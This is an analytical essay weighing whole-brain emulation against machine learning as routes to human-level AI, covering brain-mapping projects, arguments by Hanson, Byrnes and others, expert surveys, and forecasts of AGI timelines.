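Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued about how exact a copy would have to be. One pointed out that artificial networks keep working after engineers round off their weights or delete some of their connections, and suggested that brains should be at least as robust, since they evolved in noisy conditions. Hopfield's network supports this, since it still worked when he kept only the signs of its weights. Another reader replied that rounding errors are mostly independent and so tend to cancel out, while leaving out a whole signalling system causes errors that all go the same way. This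 reader gave the example of LSD, which changes how the whole brain works even though perhaps only a microgram reaches it. The reply seems right, and it fits the failures of the worm and fly models, where neuropeptides were a recurring problem.

### The Human Brain Project

Much of the public scepticism about brain simulation goes back to the neuroscientist Henry Markram. In 2009 he said it was possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project's best-known goal was to simulate the human brain.

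In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. A mediator largely agreed with them, Markram lost his leading role, and the project turned to building tools for other researchers. When it ended in 2023, it had cost the EU and its partners roughly €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, and computers whose chips imitate neurons, but not a working simulation of a human brain. In 2015 Markram's separate Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published its best-known model, a reconstruction of 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex.

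Antena 3 says that attempts such as the Human Brain Project largely failed. The project did fall short of its original promise, but researchers still use some of its tools. That shortfall does not show that emulation is impossible, because the project never tried to scan and copy an individual brain. It did show that more computing power and a large budget could not make up for missing data.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that Stanford University announced on 2 November. Over five years, the project's scientists plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on the results. They will use a powerful MRI scanner, which measures blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the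 head.

Neither method shows individual neurons. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains 60,000 to 90,000 neurons on average, and even a very good scanner combines thousands of them into each measurement. The finished model might predict how a person's brain will respond to a film or a task, which could be valuable in medicine, but it would not be an emulation because it would contain no synapses. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses "digital twin" for something much more demanding, a copy of a single brain that can learn and adapt as the original would.

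### Learning and memory

Shiu's fly model shows that fixed wiring, with almost no other information, can be enough to predict some of an animal's simple responses. This is evidence for emulation because the predictions could easily have failed, as they did for much of the activity in the worm. But the synapses in the model never change. Eon's fly uses the same model, and the company acknowledges that plasticity, learning, and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A real fly that has just eaten responds to sugar differently from a hungry one, while Eon's virtual fly responds to each encounter much as it did to the last.

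A test of memory would need a different design. Flies can learn to avoid an odour that is paired with electric shocks. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one odour and some to avoid another, map their brains, and build the models without knowing which fly had learned what. If each model then avoided the odour its fly had learned to avoid, the scan must have captured a memory. Synapse counts might not be enough, because synapses can grow stronger or weaker without changing in number. Such an experiment is also still very expensive, because a single map requires 44 working years of proofreading.

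Carboncopies Foundation also wants emulations to pass tests of their internal activity, such as whether a model has the same internal compass as a living fly. This compass is a ring of neurons that tracks the direction the fly is facing, and an earlier model similar to Shiu's reproduced how it works. It is a good test because the neurons stay active between movements, when a pre-programmed body can't mask errors in the simulated brain. But nearly every fly has this circuit, so reproducing it doesn't show that a model copies a particular fly.

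Success with flies may therefore be weak evidence about mammals. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar from fly to fly and that their wiring determines much of what they do, while in the mammalian cortex much more depends on learning. A model based on one fly's wiring can predict the behaviour of other flies because they share most of their circuits. An emulation of a person would have to reproduce what that person has learned, and none of these experiments has recovered a learned memory from a scan.

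## Comparative arguments: which route is easier?

None of these experiments came close to copying a person, but some people still expect emulation to be the easier route. The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for it. He accepts that the brain is extremely complicated and thinks this is a reason to copy it, because people can copy things they don't understand.

### Hanson's case for copying

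Hanson compares brain emulation to running an old program on a new kind of computer. Programmers write an emulator that carries out the old machine's instructions, then run the program unchanged. They need to know what each instruction does, but not how the program works. In a brain, the types of cell correspond to the instructions, and one person's wiring corresponds to the program. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers could build an emulation if they understood only how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why that works at higher levels of organisation.

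Tim Tyler objects in *Against Whole Brain Emulation* that an ordinary emulator is simple compared with the programs it runs, whereas much of a brain's complexity is in the cells themselves, and no clean line separates the program from the machine. Research on flies gives his objection some support. Berg and colleagues sorted one male fly's neurons into 11,691 types, each of which might need its own model. But Shiu's fly model used the same properties for every neuron and still made many correct predictions.

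Hanson (2011), in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, explains why he expects simple models of cells to be enough to emulate a brain. A signal processor, such as a radio, maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. It also has a vast number of physical properties unrelated to the signal, such as the position of every atom. If these could easily disturb the signal, the device would not work, so its designer has to isolate the signal from them. Hanson argues that evolution had to do the same for brains. To copy a brain, engineers would identify its signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs, and ignore everything else.

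He points to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which replace the ear's function without simulating its physics. He adds that brains keep working after a knock on the head, and that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs. Emulations that work as well as a mildly drugged person would be enough, because he wants them to replace workers and doesn't need exact copies.

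Cochlear implants are weaker evidence for brain emulation than they seem. People who receive them usually need months of practice to understand speech well, so the implants succeed partly because a living brain learns to use the new signal. A whole-brain emulation would have no original brain to make up for its faults.

### Do small errors grow?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that emulating a brain is more like forecasting the weather than like emulating a computer. A computer's designers wrote down which details matter, but nobody did this for the brain. Any model of a neuron will therefore be slightly wrong, and Lee expected the errors to compound.

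A simple formula shows what this depends on. Suppose a model makes a new error ε at every step, and the system multiplies any existing error by λ. After n steps the total error is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^n - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

If ε is 0.01 and λ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. If λ is 1.1, the error passes 1 after 26 steps and 1,000 after 100. Hanson in effect claims that λ is below 1 for everything outside the brain's signals, while Lee thinks brains behave like weather. Brains probably do magnify some small differences, since stimulating individual neurons can change an animal's decision. But a machine can do a person's work without reproducing that person's exact behavior. A weather model can produce realistic weather even if it gets next month's rain wrong, and a copied engineer can still do engineering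 while choosing different words from the original.

Errors in how the copy learns are more dangerous than errors in how its neurons signal. djbinder's 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes the signalling between neurons, which takes milliseconds, from the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. The signalling seems robust, because patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The learning rules seem delicate, because lack of sleep and sedatives such as benzodiazepines both impair the formation of memories. A copy with slightly wrong rules might behave normally at first and then drift, much as a person can change on long-term medication. Hanson's point about mild drugs therefore applies better to a few hours of work than to years of it.

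Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, also complained that Hanson had changed his position. According to Lee, Hanson had first said that nobody needed to understand the brain in detail, but finding its key signals would require that understanding. Hanson answered that he meant only decent models of each type of cell.

Lee's other example against emulation was protein folding. Biologists knew a great deal about proteins, but he said that predicting how they fold was thought to be computationally intractable. Since 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold has predicted the structures of most proteins well. The example turned out to favour machine learning, because AlphaFold learns from known structures instead of simulating the folding.

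On Econlib in 2012, the economist Bryan Caplan dismissed Hanson's "standard theories" of minds as signal processors as "eccentric tautologies". If he is right, those theories can't show that a copied brain would have a mind. But human-level AI only has to do a person's intellectual work, so his objection doesn't affect which route gets there first.

### How many parts does a brain have?

Hanson also thinks that designing a mind is much harder than progress in neuroscience suggests. *How Good 99% Brains?* treats the brain as a large piece of software. Lines of code roughly measure how much a program's programmers had to understand, but memory and processor time don't, because a very simple routine can use a lot of both. Hanson thinks the volume of a brain region is more like processor time, so scientists who understand the easiest quarter of the brain's volume may have understood 1 per cent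 of its "code" or less.

Suppose a brain has 100 regions of equal size. Ninety-nine of them are each equivalent to 1,000 lines of code, and the last is equivalent to a million. Someone who understood only those 99 would understand 99 per cent of the brain's volume but only 9 per cent of the equivalent code, and a machine built on that knowledge might be useless.

Human brains can do a wide range of things, and software with a wide range of abilities usually has many lines of code. Hanson infers that the brain has many distinct parts, which engineers would have to understand one by one, while an emulation would copy them all together. He writes that people who expect AI first are guessing that a concise theory of intelligence exists. The single-algorithm hypothesis about the cortex would be one such theory. *Book review* (2016), a post about Hanson's *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor,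 identifies the assumption that intelligence is hard to understand as one of the most uncertain in his scenario.

Even if Hanson is right about the number of parts, he could be wrong about which route will get there first, because he compares copying a brain with understanding one, and machine learning does neither. A reader commenting on *How Good 99% Brains?* pointed out that engineers can start with a simple learning system, give it a lot of raw data and let it absorb the complexity. Language models have since learned grammar, programming and many facts that nobody wrote into them. If training can supply the content, the number of lines of code that content would fill matters much less.

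His warning about the last 1 per cent may still apply to learned systems. A system that can do nearly everything a person can, but can't learn a job over months, might be worth much less than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

Hanson seems to have kept his general outlook. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he still discussed human-level AI on a timescale of the next thousand years and contrasted the exponential growth of computing power with the steady growth of automation. That contrast makes him sceptical about fast progress in AI, but it isn't an extra reason to expect emulation soon, because emulation also depends on cheap computing.

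### Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, begins much as Hanson does, by arguing that a part of the brain can have a simple function but an extremely complicated mechanism. His example is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Its mechanism is notoriously hard to work out, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code.

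From this, Hanson concludes that engineers can replace each cell with a simple model and keep the wiring, while Byrnes concludes that they can replace the whole circuit, including the wiring. Byrnes argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same. He also points out that computer emulators depend on this kind of understanding. Even the fastest modern computer, he says, couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it had to simulate every transistor.

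Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which he thinks runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks most instincts reside. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others, in which case its purpose would have no simple description. He therefore thinks people will find it easier to understand the main principles of human intelligence than the complete design of a worm with 100 neurons. Engineers at least know which abilities they are trying to explain in human intelligence.

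He guessed that this understanding could lead to human-level AI within a few decades, though he admitted that many neuroscientists expect to need centuries. His argument is better than Hanson's if the important circuits are few or repetitive. If there are thousands of different ones, working them out by hand would take too long, and engineers would have to rely on training to find most of the functions.

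### Birds and aeroplanes

Tyler's main argument for engineered AI is that engineers seldom copy living things. Birds showed that flight was possible, but nobody learned to fly by scanning a bird, and jets and helicopters work quite differently. Similarly, the Hoover Dam isn't a copy of a beaver dam, and submarines don't closely resemble fish. He expects intelligent machines to follow this pattern, and interest in emulating brains to fade once such machines exist.

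The analogy with flight works best for single abilities. Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than any bird, but they can't find their own food, heal a damaged wing or raise young, because engineers only set out to make them fly. Human-level AI has to cover roughly the whole range of intellectual work, so flight is a better precedent for the machines engineers have built so far, which are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

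Flight was also easier to measure. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel and measured the lift of each. Nobody has an equally good measure of intelligence, but machine learning engineers can use a model's loss in predicting text as a rough substitute.

Copying nature is sometimes easier than designing a substitute. In 1982 companies began selling human insulin made by bacteria that carried a copy of the human gene. They didn't have to invent a replacement for insulin, because the gene is short and chemists could already read and write it. Engineers are likely to copy when the original is easy to read and a replacement is hard to design. A mind is certainly hard to design, but a brain is also extremely hard to read, so Tyler's conclusion looks right even though his examples are selective.

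Tyler also makes an economic argument that doesn't depend on the analogy. The organisations best placed to build intelligent machines, such as search companies and hedge funds, want systems with superhuman abilities in their own business. A scanned brain would give them a controller for a human body, and they would still need the body. He also notes that an emulation has no uses until it works, so nobody has much reason to fund the next step, whereas sales help fund learned systems. Tyler concedes that an emulation would already be educated, but he expected any machine whose training material was on the internet to learn quickly, which has been true of language models.

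In *Lena, or the road not taken*, machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin writes that a sensible futurist of 25 years ago would have bet against both technologies arriving in their lifetime. Since then, he says, machine learning has led to digital intelligence, while brain measurement has not. This is partly because far more money has been spent on machine learning. But machine learning may have attracted that money because it had more to sell along the way, in which case the difference in spending isn't an accident.

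### Would partial success be enough?

Research on emulation could also help its rival. The argument has five steps:

1. An emulation needs models of how neurons respond and how they learn, as well as a scan.
2. Scientists will acquire these piece by piece, in single circuits and small animals, long before they can run a whole human brain.
3. Some of the pieces, above all the rules by which a brain learns, would be useful to AI engineers on their own.
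4. Engineers can fill the remaining gaps by training, and anything that works will do. Emulation researchers have to find what a human brain actually does.
5. So brain-inspired AI would reach human level before a full emulation worked.

Byrnes (2023) reports in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that people worried about AI have traditionally thought it would be good for brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI, but unrealistic for this kind of reason.

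In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that emulation would depend less on theoretical insight than AI would, and more on better scanners and computers, so people should be able to see it coming. But he also thought that work towards either emulation or brain-inspired AI tends to bring the other closer, so a programme that set out to build an emulation might end up with brain-inspired AI. He considered such AI potentially more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch, because its builders could assemble pieces of the brain's design without fully understanding them.

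One reply is that scanning by itself may teach engineers very little. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't explain much of what its brain does. Engineers can read every parameter of a language model and record the activity of every unit, yet they can't write down most of the algorithms it uses. Byrnes adds that a snapshot of a cortex might show what an animal knows but wouldn't show how it works out something new, and that language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.

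For this reason Byrnes supports large wiring maps but hopes that nobody works out the cortex's learning algorithm soon. He thinks the maps would mostly help researchers understand the circuits behind innate drives. These circuits consist of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and he estimates that specialists characterise about ten groups a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

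The reply works for scanning but not for emulation as a whole. A human-level emulation has to learn, so its builders would need accurate rules of plasticity, which AI engineers would want too. The builders might avoid having to understand the rules by fitting a flexible model to recordings until it behaved like real synapses. But AI companies could then enlarge the fitted model and train it on their own tasks. A working mouse emulation would probably come years before a human one, and somebody could try the same with its cortex. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would be better than a transformer.

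Companies are already looking for such pieces. Flourish, for example, has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says the company is collecting data to find the brain's core algorithm.

The partial-success argument matters most if the sufficiency claim is false, because machine learning doesn't need help from neuroscience if known algorithms are enough. If an essential algorithm is missing, engineers may find it themselves, or emulation researchers may find it before they can emulate a complete brain, and engineers could then use it. The argument therefore makes machine learning more likely to come first even in the case most favorable to emulation.

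### Training networks on brain data

Engineers could also use recordings of the brain without understanding its algorithms at all. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *WBE and DRL*, calls the choice between learning from scratch and copying a brain in full a false dichotomy. Gwern credits the alternative to another commentator, starspawn0. Researchers would record people's brain activity or eye movements while they read, look at pictures or play games. They would then train a network to do its task and match the recordings at the same time:

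$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{brain}}$$

The first term is the usual loss, the second measures the mismatch between the network's activity and the recordings, and λ sets how much the recordings count. A label indicates only that a picture contains a cat, while a brain scan can add thousands of numbers that depend on how a person processed the picture. With recordings from many people, the network would learn what their brains have in common, so it would imitate an average brain rather than any particular person's.

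Gwern lists about two dozen studies from 2014 to 2019 that tried something related. In one, Maria Barrett and colleagues used data on where readers look to guide a network's attention, which made it better at detecting sentiment, grammatical errors and abusive language. In another, Dan Schwartz and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the brain activity of people reading. Its predictions improved, even for people whose recordings it had not seen. Its performance on ordinary language tasks didn't get worse, but that isn't evidence that brain data makes a model more capable.

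One of the most striking results on the list did not hold up. In 2016 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could use recordings from scalp electrodes to tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with about 83 per cent accuracy. Another group later found that the experiment had shown all the pictures of each kind in a single block, so the network could recognise the block from slow changes in the recording. When the group shuffled the pictures, accuracy fell to about chance.

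Gwern was surprised that brain data helped at all, but didn't claim that methods using it were the best at any task, and suspected that a larger amount of ordinary data would usually work better. That suspicion has been right so far, since today's leading language models aren't known to use brain recordings.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Adam Marblestone and Payne propose using brain maps differently, as clues for designing the rewards that train AI. They want to map the deep structures involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour, which existing maps of mammalian brains mostly omit.

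Both proposals are forms of machine learning and need much less from neuroscience than an emulation does. Even if brain data turns out to matter, a learned system could benefit from crude averages of data from many people's brains, while an emulation would still need the details of every synapse in a single brain.

### AI as the means to emulation

AI could in turn speed up emulation. Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leaders in brain mapping, expect AI to drive much of the future progress in their field, including simulations of neural circuits. Software already traces neurons far faster than people can. But AI helps most with work on a computer, and much of emulation is laboratory work. If AI makes a fraction f of a project k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

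$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

General improvements in AI would probably widen machine learning's lead, because computer work is likely to be a larger share of machine learning than of emulation. Suppose AI does computer work ten times as fast as people. An emulation project that is half computer work would then go 1.8 times as fast, and a machine learning project that is 90 per cent computer work would go 5.3 times as fast. Schons gives similar reasons for doubting that AI's help will multiply across every step of emulation. The 50 and 90 per cent shares are only illustrations, and machine learning has physical limits too, such as the time it takes to build data centres.

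Even if human-level AI already existed, djbinder thinks emulation would take at least about another year, because most of these steps have to happen in sequence:

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Grow neurons in the laboratory and work out their rules | 3–12 |
| Scan a mouse brain, run it and check its behaviour | 2–4 |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder wrote the memo with help from Claude, which produced most of the appendix calculations, and the figures are rough. They also look optimistic. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, so scanning it in three months would take about 64,000. The estimate also assumes that engineers can combine today's fastest microscopes with a method of preparing tissue that reveals enough detail. A longer delay would strengthen the conclusion about the order.

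The first emulation would also cost far more than hiring a person. djbinder estimates that it would occupy about 20,000 high-end AI processors and cost $40,000 an hour to run. At one to five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 that a senior professional might charge. A company that already had human-level AI would have little commercial reason to build an emulation.

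If finishing an emulation requires human-level AI, machine learning will have reached human level first. Emulation could still come first if learned systems became good enough to transform neuroscience but then stayed just below human level for decades. Those systems would have to be able to solve the remaining problems in neuroscience but not the remaining problems in machine learning, even after neuroscience had shown how the brain solves them.

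Emulation could also come first if governments stopped machine learning before it reached human level and let emulation research continue. djbinder thinks a global halt to AI development is unlikely, and gives it about a 10 per cent chance of being politically possible even if emulations were useful enough to justify it. The halt would also have to cover brain-inspired AI, because emulation research would keep producing the components for it.

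## Forecasts and expert surveys

Sandberg's and Schons's dates for emulation rest largely on their own judgement. Hardly any surveys have compared emulation with machine learning. The closest is a 2025 survey on the related question of which kind of computer system will be the first to have conscious experiences.

### The first digital mind

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They wanted informed views on a small field, so instead of sampling randomly they approached research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI policy organisations, and people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific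 expertise. Only two said they worked in industry.

Caviola and Saad define a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. They told participants to count only systems that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human. Participants then divided 100 per cent among four possibilities for the first digital mind. They separately estimated whether each kind of system could have experiences in principle.

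| Kind of system | First digital mind (median) | First digital mind (mean) | Possible in principle (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, such as a language model | 50% | 47.1% | 70% |
| Brain simulation, such as an emulation of a human or animal | 15% | 18.0% | 88% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems | 10% | 12.2% | 85% |
| None will ever exist | 20% | 24.5% | |

Excluding the possibility that no digital mind ever exists, the survey's mean estimates are about 61 per cent for machine learning, 23 per cent for brain simulation and 16 per cent for the rest. The last figure is only a rough guide to brain-inspired AI, because the survey did not explain "neuromorphic" to participants, and many brain-inspired systems learn from tasks and so belong under machine learning.

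Participants thought a brain simulation was the kind of system most likely to be conscious, yet few expected one to come first. Their main reason was that machine learning systems already exist and attract far more investment, while emulation still lacks the scanners and computers it needs. Some thought an emulation would come first only if attempts to create conscious learning systems stalled. Others pointed out that AI could speed up emulation.

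Participants also cited the Human Brain Project. Its failure to meet its goals may make it harder for emulation projects to raise money, even though the project never tried to copy an individual brain.

Caviola and Saad's survey asked about digital minds, not human-level AI. A learned system that did all of a person's intellectual work without experiencing anything would be human-level AI but not a digital mind. An emulated animal might also have experiences without being able to do a person's job, but the first case matters more here. Doubts about whether language models can be conscious lower machine learning's share in the survey, though they have no bearing on whether the models can do the work. If the survey had asked about human-level AI, the same people would probably have given emulation less than 23 per cent.

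Answers to another survey question, on how likely digital minds were to arrive before AGI, support this. AGI here meant AI at least as good as people at nearly all economically valuable work. The median answer was 27.5 per cent. One reason participants gave was that they expected AGI soon and emulation late. One comment was that emulation could come first only if the world agreed to halt machine learning before it reached AGI.

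The answers also varied by group. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50 per cent among the digital minds researchers and the AI researchers and policy experts, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to prove much. Still, people who choose to study digital minds probably already considered them more likely than most people do. Caviola and Saad acknowledge this bias and recommend paying more attention to the reasons behind the forecasts than to the numbers.

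### What researchers think of current methods

The best-known survey result on whether current methods are enough comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US scientific society. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) collected 475 responses. About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

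People quote the result that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presents it as support for LeCun's view that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI, while according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the question was whether neural networks alone would be enough. These are three different claims. By early 2025, engineers were already training language models to reason by reinforcement learning and connecting them to tools, so someone could doubt that larger language models would be enough and still have confidence in current approaches as a whole.

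The 76 per cent figure bears mainly on the strongest version of the sufficiency claim, that known algorithms need only more computing power and data. It is much weaker evidence about whether a combination of known algorithms could be enough, because a person who answered "unlikely" might have thought that engineers needed a new learning rule, or only that they needed to combine existing parts differently.

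AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic, rule-based AI a system would need to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least half. Symbolic methods are known algorithms too, so this result fits the claim that a combination of known algorithms would be enough, even though it seems to show strong doubt about neural networks. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If a language model writes a proof and a program such as Lean checks it, nobody can say what share of the work is symbolic.

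Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76 per cent figure comes from a self-selected group, in which people with strong opinions about AGI may be overrepresented.

The report's own panel of 24 researchers had more specific doubts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses they found in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and the lack of a structured memory for events. Evidence since then has weakened the objection about planning more than the one about continual learning. The panel was more hopeful in the chapter on embodied AI, chaired by the computer scientist Alan Mackworth. It wrote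 that researchers may already have some, or perhaps most, of the building blocks for a machine that acts in the world with human-level ability, and it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

None of this favours emulation, because AAAI's respondents doubted that one approach to building AI would succeed and most of them favoured a different one.

### Current dates for human-level AI

Forecasters now give dates from about 2028 to 2050. The latest dates come from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting events). AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*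 gives the main result.

Earlier dates come from people who follow AI closely and chose to make forecasts. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, showed two such dates in its July 2026 list of questions on AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports Legg's updated forecast.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
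|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Systems that could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | AI with a range of abilities, including robotic ones | October 2032 |
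| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | AI that passes an easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Legg, "minimal AGI" | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can | 2028 |

The forecasts differ largely because they predict different things. Legg expects "minimal AGI", which is close to human-level AI in the ordinary sense, by about 2028. He expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, between 2031 and 2034, so changing only the definition moves his date by three to six years.

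The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is higher than the one for minimal AGI in most respects. The system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, which no single person could do. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The 2050 date also leaves out the chance that no such system arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with the median date, this makes the chance of such agreement by 2050 only about 40 per cent:

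$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The same calculation gives about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the unconditional median would fall in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The forecast also depends on when the panel agrees that a system meets the definition. If a system met it in 2035 but half the panel disputed this for ten years, the answer would be 2045.

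The Forecasting Research Institute has already misreported answers to another question with this kind of wording. It asked panelists how the panel itself would later judge the pace of AI progress, but at first reported their answers as probabilities of each outcome. According to a discussion under its post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both the report and the post after readers objected.

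Wording mattered even more in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Since occupations are made up of tasks, such machines should be able to do every job too. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the phrase rather than working out a date. Their answers are also volatile, since the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before.

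Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert's estimate centres on 2035 and another's on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. The variance within each forecast is 15², or 225, and so is the variance between their central dates. If both experts moved their central dates to 2050 but kept the same standard deviations, half of the total variance would remain.

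### Extrapolating from programmers' productivity

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates when AI will be able to replace programmers. The milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

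The simplest version of the method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If u₀ is the present speed-up, u* is the speed-up at the milestone, and the gain above 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^{*}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the present speed-up at 2 and the milestone at 20, and estimates that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the milestone in about May 2028.

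The forecast date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 for the speed-up, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly a lower bound, which would push the date back to spring 2030. The forecasters also use more elaborate models. One forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gives the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030.

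An Automated Coder could still be unable to do most other jobs. The group reserves "AGI" for a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it expects later. In all its forecasts, the group also assumes that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, ignoring any slowdown that governments might impose. Its dates are therefore not directly comparable with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, because they involve a narrower milestone, a higher standard of expertise and a more favourable assumption about policy.

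### How the dates compare with emulation

Sandberg's simulations gave a median date of 2064 for emulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI only 14 years earlier, so on the slowest current forecasts it looks fairly uncertain which will come first. The two dates are comparable in one respect, since each excludes about a fifth of the possibilities, namely no agreed AGI before 2100 in the institute's survey and no emulation at all in Sandberg's model. If the two dates were independent and followed bell curves with roughly the spreads that the experts and Sandberg gave, emulation would come first about 30 per cent of the time.

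That figure is too high for human-level AI, because the institute's experts were predicting something much harder, which an emulation of an ordinary person would not achieve either. djbinder estimates that the first emulations would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional, so they would also exceed the institute's limit of five times. Sandberg's median is somewhat too early, because in some of his runs industrial brain scanning began before 2025. The dates for AI and emulation are also not independent, because the better AI gets, the more it would help with emulation.

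If the Metaculus or Legg dates are roughly right, machine learning would almost certainly reach human-level AI first, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Even Schons's optimistic schedule for emulation has only reached the mouse by then. Emulation's chances of coming first therefore depend on the slow forecasts for machine learning being right and the existing forecasts for emulation being too pessimistic.

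### How past forecasts have fared

Older forecasts offer some evidence about how far to trust the new ones. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked well-known technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. The table includes four of their answers and Markram's and Legg's forecasts from 2009.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Status in late 2026 |
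|---|---|---|
| Henry Markram, 2009 | A model of the human brain is possible within ten years | Refuted |
| Shane Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI most likely in 2025, with 90 per cent probability between 2018 and 2036 | Open, though the likeliest year has passed without agreement that it arrived |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2017 | Computers match people in the remaining areas by 2029 | Open |
| Gary Marcus, 2017 | It could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people | Open, but looks too slow |
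| Robin Hanson, 2017 | Within about a century with emulation, two to four centuries without | Open, but the second part looks doubtful |
| Rodney Brooks, 2017 | Well over 100 years for machines as intelligent and conscious as people | Open |

Markram's forecast is the only one that has clearly failed. He predicted a working simulation of a human brain within ten years, and that period ended in 2019 without one. His forecast was unusual in being short-term and specific enough to be proved wrong. Its failure should lower confidence in promises of quick emulation, but it does not count against forecasts that emulation will take until the 2060s.

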